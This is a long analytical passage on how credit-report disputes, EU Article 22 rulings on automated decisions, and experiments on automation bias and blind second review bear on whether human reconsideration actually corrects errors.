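Even with the right code, the lender's check finds only some mistakes. If the lender's file shows a debt of $2,400 and the credit report shows $24,000, the lender can see the difference and correct the report. But if the lender has recorded the debt under the wrong person, the two records match, because the report was copied from the lender's file. The lender answers that the entry is accurate, the credit bureau repeats this to the consumer, and nobody checks any evidence outside the lender's file. To find the mistake, someone has to read the consumer's letter or check who signed the loan agreement.

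Three credit bureaus that all verify a debt may not provide three independent confirmations. If each sent Sheppard's dispute to the same company, that company answered the same question three times. The shared system can also help consumers, because when a lender changes an entry, e-OSCAR sends the change to every credit bureau the lender reports to.

Lenders can also receive and answer disputes from within their own computer systems, according to e-OSCAR's *Data Furnisher API Implementation Guide*. This makes the comparison easier to automate, though the guide does not give the number of lenders that have automated it.

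### What counts as a reasonable reinvestigation

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires a credit bureau to conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation" when a consumer disputes an entry. The bureau must send the lender all relevant information within five business days and normally finish within 30 days. If the entry is wrong, incomplete or unverifiable, the bureau must correct or delete it. The CFPB has reminded lenders that they have a separate duty to investigate and correct what they have reported.

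In *Grigoryan v. Experian* (2014), a federal court in California called it well settled that a credit bureau cannot prove it investigated reasonably if it relied on the automated form alone. A bureau therefore has to show more than that it sent the form and copied the answer. However, appeals courts sided with credit bureaus that had no reason to doubt the lender in *Bagby v. Experian* (2006) and *Ghazaryan v. Equifax* (2018).

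The duty therefore depends heavily on what the credit bureau knew. The bureau has little reason to look further if a consumer writes only that a debt isn't hers, but a very good reason if she includes a letter like the one Sheppard had from the loan's account manager.

Courts provide the external review in this system, and only for people willing to sue. Sheppard sued in January 2026. TransUnion settled soon after her story appeared, but Equifax and Experian denied her allegations, according to a later ProPublica article (2026). Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes another case, in which a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a claim that three credit reporting agencies had failed to reinvestigate properly. The consumer said her report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest.

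### The case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025. It alleges that Experian accepts lenders' answers to disputes even when they make no sense, such as an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the consumer paid everything off. The CFPB says Experian routinely follows the lender even when its own files confirm the bankruptcy or settlement payment that the consumer describes. It also alleges that Experian sometimes applies preset rules that make an illogical answer look consistent, without asking the lender about it.

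Corrections may not last. If a lender deletes a debt and then sells it, the buyer can report it again, because Experian's safeguards stop only the original lender from doing so. Some consumers could not tell whether they had won their disputes, because Experian wrote that the item "was either updated or deleted".

ProPublica reports that Experian calls the suit "completely without merit" and says it investigates "every consumer dispute thoroughly". Experian also argued in court that the CFPB had praised its automated procedures and that other courts had endorsed them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), Judge Michelle Williams Court of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected that argument and let most of the claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act proceed. But she dismissed two claims of unfair practices,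 over the codes and the reliance on lenders, because the CFPB had alleged only a risk of harm, not actual harm.

The judge also held that the CFPB can challenge the process without identifying a particular error. A consumer who sues has to show that her report was wrong, so the CFPB is better placed to challenge a review that repeats the first answer by default.

In October 2025, after two rounds of amendments, the judge refused to dismiss the case, and both sides were still gathering evidence in January 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The court appears not to have ruled yet on whether the allegations are true. The case has continued even though the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work in February 2025 and the agency dropped other enforcement actions.

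### How often a dispute changes the report

The best figures on direct disputes come from Clyburn (2022), who led a House of Representatives subcommittee that obtained data from the credit bureaus. The table gives the range of annual figures for 2019 to 2021. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, reports the same results as the share of disputes that led to a change.

| Credit bureau | Disputes sent to lenders | Disputed items left unchanged | Disputed items changed |
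|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 61–62% | 53–57% | 43–47% |
| Experian | 54–56% | about 48% | about 52% |
| TransUnion | 80–82% | 47–51% | 49–53% |

About half of the disputed items changed, compared with the 35% of complaints about removed posts that succeed at Facebook. Lenders do not confirm every item they receive. Even if TransUnion changed every item it did not send to a lender, those would make up at most 20% of all disputed items, so at least another 29% must have changed after going to a lender. That is more than a third of the items lenders received, assuming both columns count the same things.

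However, a change to a disputed item may not correct the error. Experian's letters define "Updated" in four ways, some of which mean that information other than the disputed item has changed. A lender might update the date on a debt and still report it under the wrong name. A credit bureau must also delete any entry it cannot verify, so some deletions may remove accurate debts for which the lender could not produce evidence.

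The unchanged half is just as hard to interpret, since some of those entries were presumably accurate. An outside checker could settle this by comparing a random sample of verified debts with the original contracts and payment records.

Credit reports contain many mistakes. Ejaz (2021) told Congress that a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study found at least one verified error for 21% of participants, and errors serious enough to put 5% in a different risk category. In the survey for Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 27% of people who checked their reports said they had found an error about a debt. These figures do not show how well disputes correct such errors.

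The CFPB publishes separate results for people who complain through its website. It forwards these complaints to the credit bureaus and publishes their responses but does not decide who is right, so this is another reconsideration rather than an external review. The share of complaints that brought relief, usually a change to the credit report, fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Clyburn found no similar fall in direct disputes over those years. The fall in relief was probably due mainly to how the bureaus handled complaints, not to more accurate records. The CFPB found that the bureaus had failed to review most complaints because they suspected, without good evidence, that third parties were involved.

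Relief rates rose after the CFPB criticised this practice, then fell at two of the companies. ProPublica found that Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax's rate, after the company agreed in January 2025 to pay $15 million and improve its investigations, did not fall similarly.

The timing suggests that credit bureaus correct more entries when they expect a regulator to intervene, but the figures are not very reliable. The companies have used different definitions of relief. In 2022 Equifax reported giving none, although its letters suggested that it was giving about as much as the others. According to the CFPB, the three companies closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. But Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing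 abuse*, reports that complaints of all kinds, most of them about credit reporting, rose from 3.2 million to 6.6 million over the same period. The share that ended in relief therefore probably fell.

### Template letters and discarded disputes

The credit bureaus blame much of the dispute volume on credit-repair firms, which charge people to dispute negative entries, including accurate ones. Credit reporting complaints to the CFPB rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The agency now attributes the growth partly to these firms, social media influencers, and AI tools that can file complaints for people.

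Because a credit bureau must delete what it cannot verify, a firm that sends thousands of near-identical dispute letters may get some accurate debts removed. Lenders would then know less about a borrower's risk, and people with real errors would have to wait behind the mass-produced disputes. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million items. If they had reviewed every item themselves, each worker would have had about 32 seconds per item. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

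But the credit bureaus' methods for spotting these firms can also flag ordinary consumers. Equifax told Clyburn's subcommittee that it looked for letters with identical language and format from the same zip code. Experian considered similar ink colours, fonts and wording, and TransUnion looked for envelopes of the same size, colour and type. The CFPB provides template letters and has seen credit bureaus dismiss legitimate complaints that used them. When Sheppard sent her fourth challenge by certified mail, TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the letter had not come from her.

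The three companies discarded at least 13.8 million dispute submissions between 2019 and 2021 because they suspected third parties were involved. Clyburn's dispute totals exclude these submissions, so the share of all challenges that changed a report was probably lower than the table suggests.

The format of a dispute letter doesn't show whether the debt is real. The credit bureaus could contact a random sample of the people whose disputes they discarded, ask whether those people had authorised the disputes, and check the debts against original documents. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse when it tightened access to its complaint system.

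Since early 2026 the CFPB has warned people that credit bureaus may ignore their complaints if they have not first disputed the entry with the bureau. This may reduce duplicate work, but ProPublica notes that the outcomes of direct disputes are not public. According to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, the CFPB will also stop publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints, so outsiders will find it harder to see which mistakes recur.

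### When a lender refuses credit

A lender that has refused an application does not have to reconsider it if the applicant later wins a dispute over their credit report. The reinvestigation duty covers the information in the report, not the lender's decision. Another federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the reasons but gives them no general right to reconsideration. Some card issuers voluntarily reconsider applications when customers phone.

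An applicant can apply again once the credit bureau has corrected her report. Running the same software again makes sense here because the information going into it has changed.

Trying a different lender while the report is still wrong may not help. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that a mortgage he had been paying for a decade disappeared from his credit history. He tried several lenders to refinance his home or car, and each relied on the same incomplete history and said he did not have enough years of credit.

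The dispute figures do not show how many people obtained credit after their reports were corrected. A lender that published its reversal rate for refused applications would need to count those people separately from applicants who had only asked it to reconsider.

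## European rulings on when human review counts

A US lender that refuses a loan does not have to reconsider, even if the applicant later gets her credit report corrected. In the European Union, someone refused by software alone can often demand that a person step in. That right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Courts have since had to decide whether a score counts as a decision, whether an employee's approval of the software's answer makes the decision human, and what a refused customer may learn about the decision.

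### The limit on solely automated decisions

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when it rests solely on automated processing, and when it has legal effects for someone or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if:

- it needs to do so to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
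- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national laws authorising automated decisions must offer the same minimum. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

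These rights apply only when a decision is solely automated. If a lender's program refuses a loan and an employee plays a genuine part in confirming the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant cannot use it to demand reconsideration. A lender could therefore use a token reviewer to try to avoid both the prohibition and the duty to reconsider. Article 22 does not specify how much the employee must do. The Digital Services Act's rule against deciding complaints solely by automated means leaves a similar gap.

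### When a credit score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to share her data and remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

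The state data protection regulator took SCHUFA's side, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. They pointed out that if only the bank decides, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA owes the customer no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank cannot explain a score that it did not calculate.

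In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". In effect, an automated answer counts as the decision when the people who receive it nearly always follow it.

The Court did not set a percentage of low-scoring applicants that a bank must refuse to fit the description. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 clearly fits, but one that refuses 70 may not. Frequent agreement with the score does not prove that a bank's staff are careless, since a reliable score should often match a careful banker's judgment. The Court also left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which the German judges seriously doubted. A German administrative court ordered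 SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

The Court was worried about a gap in protection when one company passes a score to another. When a single company runs the software and employs the reviewer, the dispute is more likely to be about what the reviewer did.

### Uber's two reviewers

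Uber permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber said that its team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this and considered it meaningful human involvement.

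On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had based those decisions solely on automated processing, and relied on gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers whom its team in Kraków had contacted, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

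The court concluded that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, as the EU agency Eurofound puts it.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human intervention plausible. Uber's message to him had also described his alleged conduct, while the other three drivers received no details.

Both courts considered the same two-person procedure. The District Court relied on Uber's description of it, whereas the Court of Appeal looked for evidence that employees had carried it out in these cases. The Court of Appeal's approach is better, because almost any company can describe a careful procedure. However, the court found only that Uber had not shown that its employees did more than blindly approve the software's answers, so a company whose careful reviewers keep no records could also lose.

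An interview is also an imperfect test, because an employee can listen to the driver and then follow the software anyway, or find a faulty location record without speaking to the driver. But an interview lets the driver supply facts that the software didn't have.

The Court of Appeal also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified refusing the three drivers any explanation. In three rulings that day on Uber and its competitor Ola, the court largely granted drivers' requests for information (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply (Eurofound).

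A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine does not settle how much review is enough.

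Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions are usually brief. If Uber proves that employees reviewed the permanent bans, the court may have to examine what those employees did. Their review would not necessarily make the temporary suspensions lawful. The authority treats each suspension as a separate decision because the driver loses income before anyone looks at the case.

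### What makes human involvement meaningful

EU data protection regulators adopted joint guidelines on automated decisions in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human review. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds, according to PPC Land, that reviewers must overrule the software when a case warrants it. Together with the Uber ruling, the two documents suggest four requirements that a court or regulator could check.

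| Requirement | How a review can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A manager must approve any departure from the software | Cases in which reviewers overruled it |
| Competence | The reviewer does not know what the score leaves out | Training, and reasons in the reviewer's own words |
| Time | The reviewer has a minute for each file | Computer logs and daily targets |
| Access to the facts | The reviewer sees only the score or the fraud alert | Records opened and contact with the person |

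None of the three rulings sets a minimum time for review, but meeting the other requirements takes time, because a reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data in a few seconds.

An organization can easily give reviewers formal authority to reverse automated decisions. If they never do, the software may be unusually accurate, but the regulator has good reason to examine a sample of cases.

The rulings leave open how to judge a review that a customer requests after a lawful automated refusal. None of the three courts had to judge one, and the Uber case concerned people who took part in the first decision. The same test should apply, since if an employee's signature cannot make the first decision human, it can hardly count as human intervention later. But unlike the US rule for employer health plans, Article 22 does not expressly require a new reviewer or forbid deference to the first answer,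 so an employee could meet all four requirements and still start from the software's refusal.

In research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

### What a refused customer may learn

In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the ruling, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and in 2019 a court found this explanation inadequate. That decision was final, but the city of Vienna refused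 to enforce it, and CK had to go to court again.

The information she received gave her a very good credit standing, although the phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said she needed to see her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

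In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to a customer. It held that she is entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can give her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step achieves this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

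A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which balances the interests in that case. Austria could not keep its general rule against disclosure. This is a sensible compromise, because an outsider can check the company's account without publishing its formula. But after winning a final ruling, CK waited more than five years to learn what the law required.

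### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Whether such an explanation helps depends on what the customer has to prove. Under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review. Their overturn standard, for reversing the decision, is higher. CK's contradictory credit rating would easily meet the triggering standard, but it would not by itself show that she should have been given the contract, because the favourable rating might have been the mistaken one.

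Article 22 does not require someone to show a likely mistake before asking for human intervention. A company that demands proof of an error before reviewing a decision is therefore applying the standard for overturning it too early. Article 22 does not specify what should lead a reviewer to overturn the decision.

Counterfactual explanations, which the Court suggested, can be clear but useless for this purpose. "We would have approved you if you earned €5,000 more" tells an applicant how to succeed next time, but it doesn't suggest that anyone made a mistake. "We would have approved you if you were white" is strong evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a company may prefer to disclose only the first.

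A full check for discrimination can also require many tests. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. With three characteristics that each have two possible values, there are seven alternative versions of the applicant to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of alternatives themselves.

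Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. They show that even when an explanation from a common method conflicts with common sense, it reveals only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases. For example, a bank's model that favours people who ask for larger loans probably contains a mistake, but the mistake may not have affected a particular applicant. That seems enough to trigger a review but not to overturn a refusal. Proof that the bank recorded her income wrongly, and would have approved her loan with the correct figure, is much stronger evidence. The GDPR gives her a separate right to see her own data, which for many people may be more useful than an explanation of the model.

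### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK has loosened its limit on automated first decisions but kept people's rights to have those decisions reconsidered. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions.

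Under the new UK text, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder to rely on a reviewer who only signs off on a score. But the government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could tighten or loosen the test.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Under the contract exception, a company could use software alone even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. PPC Land still described the text as a proposal in August 2026.

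According to PPC Land, the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That may be true of the automated blocks, though Uber would still have had to show that they were necessary for its contracts with drivers. The finding that Uber told drivers too little would probably have stood. Both reforms make appeals more important, because fewer people would have a human involved in the initial decision.

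### Whether human review is the right remedy

When Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, announced the Uber fine, she said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being." Defenders of this view argue that a person who stands to lose her income deserves to have someone hear her and answer her, however accurate the software is. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which Abiri uses to argue that second looks make decisions more acceptable, offers some support. Defenders also argue, more practically, that a person can respond to unusual facts that nobody anticipated when writing the software, such as a driver's detour around a flooded road.

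Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, challenges both arguments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable and shifts blame onto the employees who operate them. On this view, an appeal that makes people feel heard but corrects nothing is itself dangerous. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and let the public examine that case before the system starts.

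Defenders of human review can answer that an appeal is often a different task from supervising a stream of recommendations, because the appellant has already identified the case and may bring new evidence. UK disability tribunals and the staff who rechecked Michigan's fraud findings both corrected decisions after hearing from the people concerned. These reviewers could do more than approve an answer on a screen, so their corrections support Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement more than they support a general promise of human review. His argument is strongest against policies that require a reviewer but never measure what the reviewer changes, and it is a weak reason to abolish a review that demonstrably corrects mistakes.

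Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to have a human make decisions about them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds that such a right is not justified by concerns about accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons or wider social harms. Human judgement can also be biased and hard to explain. He would usually prefer an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also address due process, privacy and discrimination.

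Adding human reviewers can make decisions worse. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers look at all 1,000, correct half of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 10% of the right ones. They fix 50 errors and create 90, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 140.

A triggering standard can change that result. If 80 of the wrongly refused applicants and 80 of the others can show a serious possibility of error, the same reviewers fix 40 mistakes and create eight, so the total number of mistakes falls to 68. But 20 wrongly refused applicants never get a review, perhaps because they could not obtain the evidence. The two kinds of error also may not be equally serious. A bank that lends to someone it should have refused may lose some money, while a driver whose income is wrongly cut off may lose his home.

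The main difficulty with Huq's alternative is that calibration describes groups. In the usual statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 200 of every 1,000 borrowers it rates at a 20% risk of default do default. One of those borrowers may still have a stranger's debt on her file. Huq's wider right could include a way to correct the record, after which the lender could rerun the model without involving a person. That would work for a false entry, but not for the driver's flooded road if the model cannot take the flooding into account.

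Human review and a right to accurate software therefore address different failures. An independent test of the whole system is much better than human review at finding a bad rule, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, but a driver with an unusual explanation needs someone who will hear it and can restore his account.

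## Experiments on people shown a suggested answer

Under the US rule for employer health plans, appeal reviewers must not defer to the first refusal, but they may read it before they decide. Ben Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms as policies require. Researchers can test how well people do this by showing them a suggestion the researchers know is wrong, or by hiding an earlier answer from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

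Automation bias is one reason a reviewer might repeat the first answer. Another is anchoring, which keeps people close to the first answer they see, whoever gave it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. Experiments with AI suggestions may therefore be relevant to reviewers who read a colleague's decision, such as the British officials who reconsider disability benefit decisions.

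### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If someone sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a contest. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's own review is usually the only check on the creditor's papers. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, though the files average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

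The researchers then built an AI assistant that marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages it relies on. Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute training course and reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some saw the assistant's recommendations and the others worked alone. The majority answer of three trained annotators was treated as correct.

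| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
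| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were also about a quarter faster on each requirement.

We can't tell from the averages alone whether those students checked anything, because a student who accepted every recommendation would have scored 93%, almost the same as the 94% they achieved. The AI's mistakes are a better test, and Worledge and colleagues found that the students caught most of them. The students also followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly.

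The published accuracy rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors this deference caused. Across 204 case reviews and seven requirements, the AI was wrong about 100 times and the students using it were wrong about 90 times. If the students caught more than half of the AI's mistakes, they followed fewer than 50, so at least 40 of their errors occurred where the AI was right. Some of these may have come from the website, which marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out. Even so, distrust or haste may have caused nearly as many errors as deference.

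The assistant helped most when the students could check its answer quickly. In 18 cases the creditor had asked the court for more than its complaint allowed. Unaided students noticed this 11 times and assisted students 17 times. Defects in the chain of ownership take more reasoning to find, and each group caught only three of six. These numbers are small, but they fit five earlier experiments with 731 participants in total, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone.

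### How often people follow a wrong suggestion

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment on mammograms, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

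| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much worse a wrong suggestion is than no suggestion. But the radiologists could see the scan and still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

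Training doesn't reliably prevent people from following wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower overall than the others, after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect their scores on the other three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed recommendations.

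Some experts do resist wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

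Other people follow the machine selectively. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 where they had been right and it was wrong.

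Physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so those the AI had already persuaded may have read them more generously. Still, the result is a reason for caution about draft refusals that quote a policy or a medical guideline. The quotation can be accurate even when the conclusion is wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the quotation will miss the mistake.

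Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, but that total includes assessments where the AI was right. The dermatology physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of decisions (17 of 48), but their rate is about 2% when all their assessments are counted. For appeals, the more useful figure is how often a reviewer gives in when the first answer is wrong.

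The European Commission's behavioural research team ran an experiment in which about 1,400 bank and human resources staff in Germany and Italy chose whom to hire or lend to after seeing advice from either a fair or a biased AI. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the staff "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so their resistance gave no particular protection against discrimination.

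### Hiding the first answer from the second reader

Studies of breast screening have much larger samples, although the suggestion comes from a colleague. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and in England other experts settle any disagreement about whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.12 million women at 43 English centres. The second reader could see the first reader's decision for about two-thirds of them.

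When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. This may be because second readers fear missing a cancer that a colleague has flagged more than they fear an unnecessary recall. An insurer's reviewer with targets to meet might fear a different mistake, so seeing the first answer might affect them differently.

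Hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader did not clearly change the number of cancers found. Centres that hid it recalled slightly fewer women, 3.96% instead of 4.16%, but centres chose for themselves whether to do so. First readers at these centres also recalled fewer women, even though they decided before there was a second decision, so the difference may not have come from hiding decisions. Hiding them added only about two disagreements to settle per 1,000 women.

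A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a clearer benefit from blind second reading. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% otherwise. Blind reading also led to about 2.4 more biopsies of women without cancer per 1,000 screens, counting two types of biopsy. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements.

Second readers of mammograms also take account of who read first. In Scotland, they start without seeing the first reader's opinion but may then look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 cases and found more agreement when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, but no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. Following a better colleague can be sensible, but it makes the second opinion a weaker check.

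The shift was much larger in a European study of bullet and cartridge comparisons. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the first examiner's conclusions when they worked blind and with 12.5% when they didn't. The study used real casework, so nobody knew the right answers. Scurich and Albright (2026) point out in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that it therefore did not show whether blind checking catches errors. The extra disagreements could include mistakes by the second examiner. But agreement from someone who has seen the first answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

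In Rhode Island, three examiners agreed that cartridge cases matched, although a different type of gun had fired one of them. According to Scientific American, visible differences, such as rounded and square corners, should have ruled out the match immediately, and checking by colleagues who knew the first result made the problem worse.

Unlike the firearms study, fingerprint research has known correct answers. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* examined cases where an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match. When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they repeated 30% of these mistakes. The researchers estimated that a different examiner working blind would repeat 19%. A new, blind reviewer therefore catches most of the errors, but fewer than if the two examiners' mistakes were unrelated. Examiners missed 8.8% of true matches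 overall, so a second examiner is about twice as likely as usual to miss a match that a colleague has missed.

An appeals office cannot fully copy this method. Reviewers know the first answer was unfavourable because the appellant is challenging it. The office can hide the score, the reasons and the name of the first decision-maker. To hide the outcome as well, it would have to remove references to the refusal from the appellant's papers and mix the appeals with cases it had approved.

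### What the remedies achieve and cost

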